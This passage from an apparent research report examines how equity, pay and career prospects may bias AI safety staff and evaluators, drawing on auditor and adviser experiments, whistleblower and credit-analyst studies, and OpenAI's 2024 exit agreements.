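The researchers also varied how agents earned their main fee. Some got a flat $9. Others got $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million that the price moved in their client's favour. A third group got $3 and could get up to $10 of "future business", which the client awarded after the negotiation. The type of fee did not significantly affect the private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a good price, gave estimates that favoured their clients.

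This result counts against the idea that cash pay makes assessors neutral, but the test of pay was weak. It divided 56 agents between two roles and three kinds of pay, which left about nine people in each group, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The payments were also tiny.

Pay did affect what agents told their clients. Among agents hoping for future business, 17% endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half in the other two groups. Two thirds of the changes suggested by the agents hoping for future business pushed the client's position further in the direction the client already wanted, so these agents were mostly not being more critical.

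In a follow-up with another 112 people, all agents received a flat $9 and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat next to them, and others chatted with them for a few minutes about topics like home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients showed less than half as much bias as the rest, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance. The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% accepted, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

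Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Age and experience made no difference. The gap is modest, but these auditors gained nothing by approving the accounts and had unusual reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

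These findings give some support to the Anthropic employee's view that colleagues and friends distort judgment more than equity does. If working for one side is enough to bias people, paying safety staff in cash would leave much of the bias. However, the agents in the E-Settle experiments had to argue for their client before giving a private estimate, so a safety researcher who only tests models may be less affected than one who also defends the company in public.

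### Internal auditors with bonuses and shares

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's accounts and controls, so their position is closer to that of a developer's safety staff. Some also receive bonuses or own shares in the company.

Schneider (2010), in *Determining whether there are any Effects of Incentive Compensation and Stock Ownership*, studied whether incentive pay and stock ownership make internal auditors reluctant to investigate further when they should. Further investigation might lower the company's reported earnings, and so reduce the auditor's bonus or the value of their shares. Few people would admit to holding back for that reason, so Schneider used the randomised response technique, in which chance hides what any individual has admitted.

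In a simple version of the technique, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. If 700 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The remaining 200 are 40% of the 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the whole group would truthfully say yes.

Schneider found that a sizeable proportion of internal auditors were reluctant to extend their checks, but that neither incentive pay nor share ownership affected their decisions. This is direct evidence against equity biasing an assessor's judgment. But the technique that makes people more candid also makes the results less precise. In the coin example, a researcher would need 3.5 times as many people to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question. Schneider could therefore have missed a modest effect of share ownership. The auditors' reluctance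 must also have other causes, which a change in pay would not remove.

A survey by the accounting professor Venkataraman Iyer, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, found that internal auditors with profit-based pay were more inclined to suggest writing down an asset, but their pay was not randomly assigned.

The hope of promotion may matter more than shares. In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which managers and the board's audit committee disagreed about a large investment. They varied whether the auditors reported to managers or to the committee, and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. The prospect of a management career shifted the auditors' judgments towards what managers wanted. A safety researcher who hopes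 to run a product team might be influenced in a similar way, even without equity.

Equity may even make people stricter if they have to hold it for long enough. In an experiment led by Jim Bierstaker of Villanova University, 56 audit committee members considered a dispute between managers and an outside auditor. According to Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support*, some imagined being paid only in cash, and others mostly in short-term or mostly in long-term stock options. Long-term options made them more likely to support the auditor. One possible reason is that misleading accounts can raise a share price for a year but tend to hurt people who still hold the shares when the truth comes out. By the same logic, safety staff with long vesting schedules would have a reason to worry about flaws that will surface later, but only if those flaws would hurt the company.

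### Disclosing the conflict

Carlsmith publicly disclosed his Anthropic equity, which is much easier than giving it up. The disclosure lets readers treat his views on the company with some skepticism, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

In one experiment, 147 students played a game with six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess of its value. Before guessing, they received written advice from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that each jar held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups the estimator saw a disclosure of this in large bold type under the advice. Advisers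 also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the averages from Cain's dissertation, which describes the same experiment in more detail.

| | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
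| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict gave advice $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, the exaggeration more than doubled, to $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings was only borderline significant.

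Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect the reader to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

The advisers' private estimates hardly changed, and the small differences could be chance. The advisers mostly knew their advice was too high, but the E-Settle agents seem to have believed their own biased valuations. Part of the reason may be that the agents had to build a case for one side from ambiguous information, whereas the advisers only had to write down a number for a jar they had held. Judging whether a new model is dangerous is much more like valuing E-Settle than estimating the jar.

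The coin game also had a flaw, because students generally guessed too low and inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, though individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had extra information about recent sales and tax valuations, and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses.

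The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, while those with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 when it was undisclosed and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly when they learned of the conflict, and this tended to make their guesses more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the coin game.

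Later researchers found that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) ran the coin game online with simulated advice based on the original results. Disclosure could help when advisers knew only a little more than the people they advised, but tended to hurt when they knew much more. Disclosure also helped when people could turn to an unbiased adviser, although they were poor judges of when they needed one. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

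In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of the more encouraging experiments are unrealistic. Disclosure works best in the laboratory when it makes very clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, but conflicted doctors are often sincere, and the same is probably true of conflicted safety staff. Safety staff also know far more about a developer's models than almost anyone who reads their reports, which is the situation in which Robertson found disclosure least useful. A reader who learns that the head of a safety team owns $10 million of shares has no good way to tell whether a 2% risk estimate should be 3% or 20%. A second assessment by someone with no stake would be far more informative.

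### What carries over to AI safety staff

None of these experiments used people who evaluate AI models, and the stakes were much lower than at an AI developer. An adviser in the coin game could gain at most $5.50 from a misleading suggestion, while the average Anthropic employee has millions of dollars in unvested options. Larger sums could cause more bias, but they also make the conflict harder to overlook. The Gujarat fees were also small, under $1,100 per audit, but they came from the auditors' real business.

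Expertise does not seem to protect people much from bias, since professional auditors favoured an imaginary client. Technical skill might help AI assessors notice a flawed test, but it could also help them find a clever reason to dismiss a worrying result.

Most of these laboratory sessions involved strangers who would not work together again, whereas safety staff may spend years with the same managers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use an account they call "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Long relationships can also encourage honesty if the assessor's mistakes eventually become public. In the house experiment, advisers kept exaggerating even though they knew their partners would learn the true price of some houses, but they had only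 four rounds and their careers were not at stake.

The participants also had no prior view on E-Settle, whereas many people join a safety team because they already think AI could cause a catastrophe. That sense of purpose may protect their judgment. *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, a dissertation at Emory University, describes an experiment in which auditors thought about why they found their work worthwhile in itself. They then looked for more evidence against the conclusion that their incentives favoured, and judged the evidence they had gathered to be less supportive of it. A developer could try this exercise cheaply, though it might have the opposite effect on an assessor who believes that the company's success is good for the world.

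Equity can also affect who takes the job. Random assignment deliberately removes that effect, so even a perfect randomized experiment would not measure it.

The Gujarat reforms would be easiest to copy where an assessor's work can be checked. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, and a developer could pay a bonus when the two results agree. Nobody can check an estimate that a model has a 4.5% chance of causing serious harm this way, so a bonus for agreeing with a second estimate might teach assessors to guess what the other team will say.

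Researchers could repeat the accounting experiment with AI assessors by giving them identical test results and telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a government had. The researchers would need about 230 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among accountants, and that many would be hard to recruit from such a small profession. Testing the effect of equity would be harder still, because a developer would have to randomly assign new safety staff to receive either shares or cash of equal value, and then ask both groups to judge the same models.

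## What company data show about stock, staying and speaking up

Companies rarely let researchers assign equity at random, so economists have studied how people behaved after events outside their control changed their equity or job prospects. Most of these people were executives, ordinary employees and credit analysts, whose work differs from that of AI safety staff. But their own money and careers were at stake, which was not true in most of the laboratory experiments.

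### Equity and staying in the job

Comparing departure rates at companies with short and long vesting schedules can be misleading. Boards may choose longer schedules during a boom, when executives also get more outside job offers, and those offers could cancel out the schedules' effect on retention. Executives who care least about losing unvested equity may also be the most willing to accept a long schedule. Perhaps for these reasons, several earlier studies found no link between unvested equity and departures.

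In December 2004 a new US accounting rule, FAS 123-R, created a better test. It forced companies to count stock options as an expense, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the expense on the old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 firms that did this. On average, their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner, so a chief executive who left could keep an extra $0.8 million of options, about a year's equity pay.

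These firms may have differed from others in ways that also affect departures. A company short of cash might care more about protecting its reported profit and also be more likely to lose its chief executive. A board might also have sped up vesting as a farewell gift to a chief executive who was already leaving. The researchers therefore relied on differences in the deadline, which depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had chosen their year-end dates long before, and the two groups had previously lost chief executives at the same rate.

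Departures rose first in the group with the earlier deadline and about a year later in the other, as would be expected if early vesting causes executives to leave. The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early raised the voluntary departure rate from 5% to 21.2% among chief executives and from 8.8% to 21.3% among a wider group of top executives. At these rates, about 16 of every 21 chief executives who left would have stayed, at least for the time being, if their options had kept to the old schedule.

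The increase was larger among chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer or whose unvested options were worth more. In further checks reported in a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not leave more often, and that the pattern did not appear in the years before the rule. They caution that the estimate applies to companies whose decision to speed up vesting depended on the deadline, and may not fit companies that would never have done so.

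Share prices fell by about 1.5% around the announcements of the departures, and the companies later raised their remaining executives' pay by 11% on average. Anthropic's listing probably had an effect similar to early vesting for staff who had already worked long enough, because it met the last condition on most of the company's RSUs.

Some of the chief executives who left would presumably have gone a year or two later anyway. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, examined this kind of delay among staff at companies that granted options widely. To separate the effect of the options from that of working for a good employer, they compared grants made before the stock market rose with grants made before it did badly. Options are worth little after a fall, so they should not keep anyone then, but staff who simply like their employer should stay either way.

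Turnover fell only when the market had done well. This is fairly convincing evidence that the options kept people from leaving, because other employers also hire more in good times, which should have raised turnover. Turnover was about two percentage points lower in each of the first three years, but 87% of the total reduction reversed in the fourth, when the options had probably fully vested. In a company of 1,000 people, this means about 60 fewer departures over three years, then 52 extra ones in the fourth. Some companies had made another large grant by then, which probably hid part of the reversal.

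*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), the newest study, compared how often individual employees quit just before and just after vesting dates, whose timing was close to random. It found that the rate at which option holders quit rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, and that the options had delayed departures by three to five months. Only voluntary departures increased, so dismissals don't explain the rise. Executives also wait for their equity to vest. For example, Angela Ahrendts announced in 2013 that she was leaving the fashion company Burberry for Apple, but stayed for almost a year, until £8 million of equity had vested.

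A developer that wants to keep an experienced assessor for a decade therefore has to keep making new grants. Even a short delay in leaving can help, since an assessor who stays another six months may finish testing the next model. But equity keeps people who would otherwise have left, and some of them may have wanted to leave because they disagreed with the company. Staff are also likely to be most afraid of annoying managers in the months before a vesting date.

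### Options and silence

Staff who know that their company is misreporting its profits can lose a lot of money if the truth comes out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. Options magnify such a loss. Suppose an employee can buy shares for $50 and misreporting has pushed the price up to $60. Each option would bring a gain of $10, but a 20% fall would take the share price to $48 and wipe out that gain.

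Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether stock options keep ordinary staff quiet. They compared 663 companies accused of misreporting in 784 shareholder lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, with companies that had faced no such accusation. The accused companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the others. They also granted more than they had in years without violations.

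Call and colleagues then looked only at companies accused of misreporting. Posner (2016) quotes the study's averages: companies with an employee whistleblower granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at companies without one. The researchers concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to keep quiet. Rajgopal went further in a press release published by Athens CEO as *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), saying that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

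But companies also have innocent reasons to grant options. *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees*, which covers 756 firms in the mid-1990s, found that companies use more options when they need capital or have trouble raising it, and that they seem to use options to attract and keep staff. A fast-growing company that is short of cash might grant more options and, separately, be more tempted to exaggerate its profits. It would then look as if the company granted the options to keep employees quiet, even if it only wanted to save cash.

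Comparing each company with its own other years rules out the possibility that the accused companies were always more generous with options, but a temporary cash shortage or hiring boom in the years of misreporting could still explain the link. Identifying cases through shareholder lawsuits could also exaggerate it. Dyck and colleagues note that law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so companies with volatile shares are more likely to be sued. If those companies also grant more options, lawsuits and options would go together even if no company tried to silence its staff.

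*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested part of the innocent explanation. It found that when ordinary staff received more options, companies managed their reported earnings more, mostly by changing what the business did rather than its accounting estimates. For example, a company might postpone maintenance to improve this year's profit. Neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued shares explained the link, and it was weaker where others monitored the company more closely. This makes it more plausible that options affect how ordinary staff behave, but managing earnings is different from staying silent about fraud.

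In a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan called the evidence on silence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and thought researchers still had to rule out other explanations. That seems right. Options probably discourage some people from speaking up, since the incentive is clear and the difference in grants is large, but the study can't show how many. The extra options would be more suspicious if they had gone mainly to people who could see the misreporting, such as accounting staff, than if they had gone equally to everyone.

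Undetected fraud could also make the difference look smaller than it is. If everyone who knew about a fraud kept quiet because of their options, and nobody else discovered it, the company would count as honest. That would raise the average grant among the supposedly honest companies.

Whether managers intend to buy silence matters little for AI safety staff, since a company like Anthropic gives equity to staff of all kinds. The bigger difference is that accounting fraud is clearly illegal and revealing it almost always lowers the share price, while a safety researcher may be worried about something legal that investors may not react to at all. The financial reason to stay silent could therefore be much weaker.

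### The form and the amount of pay

Accounting staff resemble safety staff more than the average employee does, because both write reports that can disappoint their own managers. *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that companies with relatively well-paid accounting staff tend to publish better financial reports. Reports tend to be worse when more of that pay is contingent rather than fixed. Both patterns were stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

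These findings give some support to Scholl's proposal to pay assessors well, but in cash. They also suggest that the proposal would matter most at a company whose leaders hold a lot of equity. However, the findings are correlations, and a well-run company may both pay its accountants generously and have good controls. In that case, raising pay elsewhere would not improve the reports.

Money can also encourage people to speak up. In the United States, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such fraud is more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other industry differences. The successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million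 on average, more than five times the average value of an Anthropic employee's unvested options.

Without such a reward, an employee who speaks up usually has much more to lose than to gain. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower was not individually identified. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. An outside auditor that exposed a fraud was also more likely to lose the client, and Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that it won more business elsewhere.

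Auditors nevertheless exposed 24% of the fraud cases, up from 6%, after a new professional standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The companies they audited still paid them. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also just made auditors far more cautious, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, including intelligence and energy. For each case, the researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports, and recorded details such as the whistleblower's motives and what happened to them afterwards.

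Money was a motive in eight of the 30 cases, or 27%. Five whistleblowers hoped for money from outside, such as a share of a fine, and five expected to gain within their own organisation, so two had both motives. At least 26 had a moral motive. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money matters little to potential whistleblowers.

Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation. The number is a range because the sources were unclear in some cases. Harassment was the most common kind, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. The proportion is lower than the 82% in the fraud study, but that figure covers only employees who gave their names and is based on their own allegations.

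The sample probably leaves out many people who reported something quietly and kept their jobs, or who never revealed their names, because famous cases are easier to find. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how they chose the cases. With a sample of only 30, a few different cases could change the percentages a lot.

The most serious gap for judging the effect of equity is that the sample includes only people who spoke up. People who discover wrongdoing and say nothing rarely become publicly known, so researchers have no list of them to study. Suppose 1,000 people with equity and 100 without it discover something dangerous at work, and 1% of the first group and 10% of the second report it. Each group produces ten whistleblowers. A researcher who studied only those 20 would find that half held equity and could easily conclude that equity makes no difference,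 even though the people without it were ten times as likely to report the danger.

Beri and Baker tried to reduce the problem by recording what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent. They also checked whether concern about harming the organisation had discouraged the whistleblowers, and found that it had in only two cases. But people who were very worried about harming their employer or its share price probably never became whistleblowers. Call and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with companies accused of wrongdoing, whether or not an employee had spoken up.

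### The hope of a job at the assessed firm

An outside evaluator may own no shares in a developer and still hope to work there one day. The best evidence on this comes from credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Analysts at these agencies often leave for better-paid jobs at the firms they rate.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings these analysts gave with those of other agencies. Suppose Moody's normally rates a company one notch (one step on its scale) higher than another agency does, but the gap grows to two notches shortly before the Moody's analyst leaves to join that company. An improvement in the company's finances should have raised both agencies' ratings, so the extra notch is probably inflation. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison because it measures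 how much a difference changes.

The researchers found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated their other ratings, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality. Sincere admiration for a company could still explain why an analyst both rated it highly and accepted a job there, but only if that admiration was mistaken.

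Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Kempf linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt issued between 2000 and 2009. Banks create this debt by bundling loans such as mortgages and selling shares of the income. A separate team at Moody's later updated the ratings, and Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how little the ratings had to change, comparing analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time.

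About 27% of the analysts went on to work for a prestigious investment bank. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation better than average was 78% more likely to get such a job, an increase of 5.5 percentage points over an average chance of roughly 7%. The result was similar when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which Moody's could not influence.

Banks may hire the most able analysts, who would have been just as accurate without the prospect of a new job. To test whether the prospect itself improved their work, Kempf compared each analyst's ratings as their chance of a bank job changed. One method used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. The other used moves to banks by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. Both methods suggested that when an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation,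 their accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's securities made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, though optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chance of a bank job in general. According to ProMarket, analysts who moved became worse at rating their future employer's securities in their last year at Moody's.

The two studies are therefore compatible. An analyst who wants a bank job can show skill with almost any rating, but can win a particular bank's favour only with ratings of that bank's securities. Suppose an analyst rates 100 securities, five of them from the bank that will hire them. The ratings of those five are wrong by 4 notches on average, and the other 95 by 2.2. The overall average error is 2.29 notches, which is better than the average rating change of 2.69 notches in Kempf's data. Researchers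 would judge this analyst unusually good if they studied all 100 ratings, but captured by the bank if they studied only the five.

Direct contact with the future employer was also uncommon. In a 2017 draft, Kempf reported that half of the 66 analysts who joined a bank had rated its securities at some point, but only 14 had done so in their last year. Kempf saw a similar pattern in research on other professions, where studies that follow everyone who changes jobs tend to find that the prospect of a new job improves their work. For example, stricter lawyers at the US financial regulator were more likely to get jobs at private law firms. But studies of people who dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favouritism. US patent examiners, for instance, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

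The risk of favouritism is probably higher with AI evaluators than it was with these analysts. An analyst could rate one bank's securities and hope to work for any of about twenty others. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an outside evaluator who wants to work for one of them will probably have tested its models. Barring people from joining a firm they recently assessed would rule out a few possible jobs for a credit analyst, but it could rule out most of the best-paid jobs for an AI evaluator.

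The improvement in accuracy may also depend on whether employers can see who does good work. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards can show that it works, but an estimate of catastrophic risk is so hard to check that it is weak evidence of skill. The hope of a job might therefore make evaluators better at finding specific flaws but more lenient in their overall verdict.

Safety staff already work for the company they assess, so their equivalent is the hope of promotion, which also swayed the internal auditors in the experiment by Hoos and colleagues. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, studied 177 Moody's analysts who rated company debt. More accurate analysts had better careers at Moody's, but those whose ratings were more pessimistic than S&P's or a statistical model's had worse ones. An increase of one standard deviation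 in accuracy raised the likelihood of a good career outcome by about 60%, while the same increase in pessimism lowered it by about 30%.

Moody's also seemed to penalise warnings that investors took seriously. Analysts whose downgrades caused especially large share price falls were 36% to 53% less likely to have a good outcome the following year. A company that Moody's had downgraded was about 50% more likely to have a different analyst a year later, though the new analysts were no less pessimistic. Safety researchers who see colleagues lose promotions or assignments after giving warnings may become more cautious about giving their own.

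## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI's contracts explicitly tied equity to silence, whereas Call and colleagues could not show that companies granted stock options in order to keep staff quiet. Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI without promising never to criticise the company risked losing their vested equity. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) made this public on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The terms were not specific to safety staff, but many of those leaving at the time had worked on safety, and some former employees had gone on to test AI models or advise governments.

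### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI's staff held their equity as "units" in a holding company, and they tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good. But Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and found that departing employees received a letter giving them 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims against the employer, if they wanted to keep their vested units. Companies often offer extra severance pay in return for a general release, but OpenAI offered people equity they had already earned.

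The release also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, quotes part of the clause, in which signers promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban was not limited to false statements, so accurate but damaging criticism might have broken it. Anyone who broke it would owe OpenAI for all resulting damage, with no stated limit.

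Signers also had to keep the terms secret for life, and according to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize OpenAI had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. The secrecy also made it awkward to announce a release from the agreement, and one former employee asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission first.

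Employees had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

The holding company's own documents also let OpenAI cut to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, and decide who took part in tender offers. When a former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, instead of warning him that it could cancel his units. Exclusion was nearly as serious, because OpenAI had no plans to list its shares, so he might never be able to sell his units.

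Former staff depended on these sales for longer than current staff did. In June 2024 CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million. A current employee with $8 million of vested units could therefore have sold them all in one offer, while a former employee with the same amount would have needed four. OpenAI hoped to hold about one offer a year, so the former employee would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the company for several years, even without signing anything.

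### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned two years later, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, putting at risk equity that TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* values at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000.

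He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, although he did not yet know what he would say. Refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion of the company, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender the equity. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." If OpenAI's statement is true, Kokotajlo never lost his units. But he made his decision expecting to lose them, so it still shows how much he was willing to give up.

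### Altman's denial and the signed documents

On 18 May Sam Altman apologised for the provision on cancelling equity. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the company had never taken any back, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May Vox published documents with executives' signatures.

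| Document | Signed by | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, head of human resources | Required a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Offered only vested equity in return for the employee's silence |
| Holding company documents, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Let the company cancel vested units and choose who could sell |

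Altman may have signed the holding company documents without reading them closely, since chief executives sign a lot of long legal papers. This explanation is less plausible for the separation letter, which stated the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI's representatives were warning departing employees about their equity by email that spring, so at least some managers must have known how the company was using the provision. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the holding company documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, though Kwon apologised for the distress.

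### The reversal and its exceptions

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released most past employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

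In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. If Piper is right about Anthropic, the people running OpenAI's main rival, who know a lot about OpenAI's early safety work, may still be barred from criticising OpenAI.

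The forum post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and only five had publicly reported being free of it. The post asked others who were free to say so, which would make the silence of anyone still bound more noticeable. Piper was confident that OpenAI had kept its word. About half a dozen former employees Piper spoke to before the reversal later confirmed their release, as did many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive a letter, but those Piper knew of could get a release by asking.

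The announcement left unclear who could sell. In June OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure", and that it did not expect this to change. The amount people could sell still differed because of the $2 million limit. One former employee had asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back, and had not received an answer when CNBC published its report.

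In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. One of them, Todor Markov, alleged in a separate declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. According to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), Markov said that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. However, he had since joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* reports that the judge refused the brief because it made factual claims that did not help with the legal questions. She therefore did not decide whether Markov's allegation was true.

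### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 a complaint by one or more anonymous whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. Their law firm summarised it in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways:

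- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that US law offers to whistleblowers.

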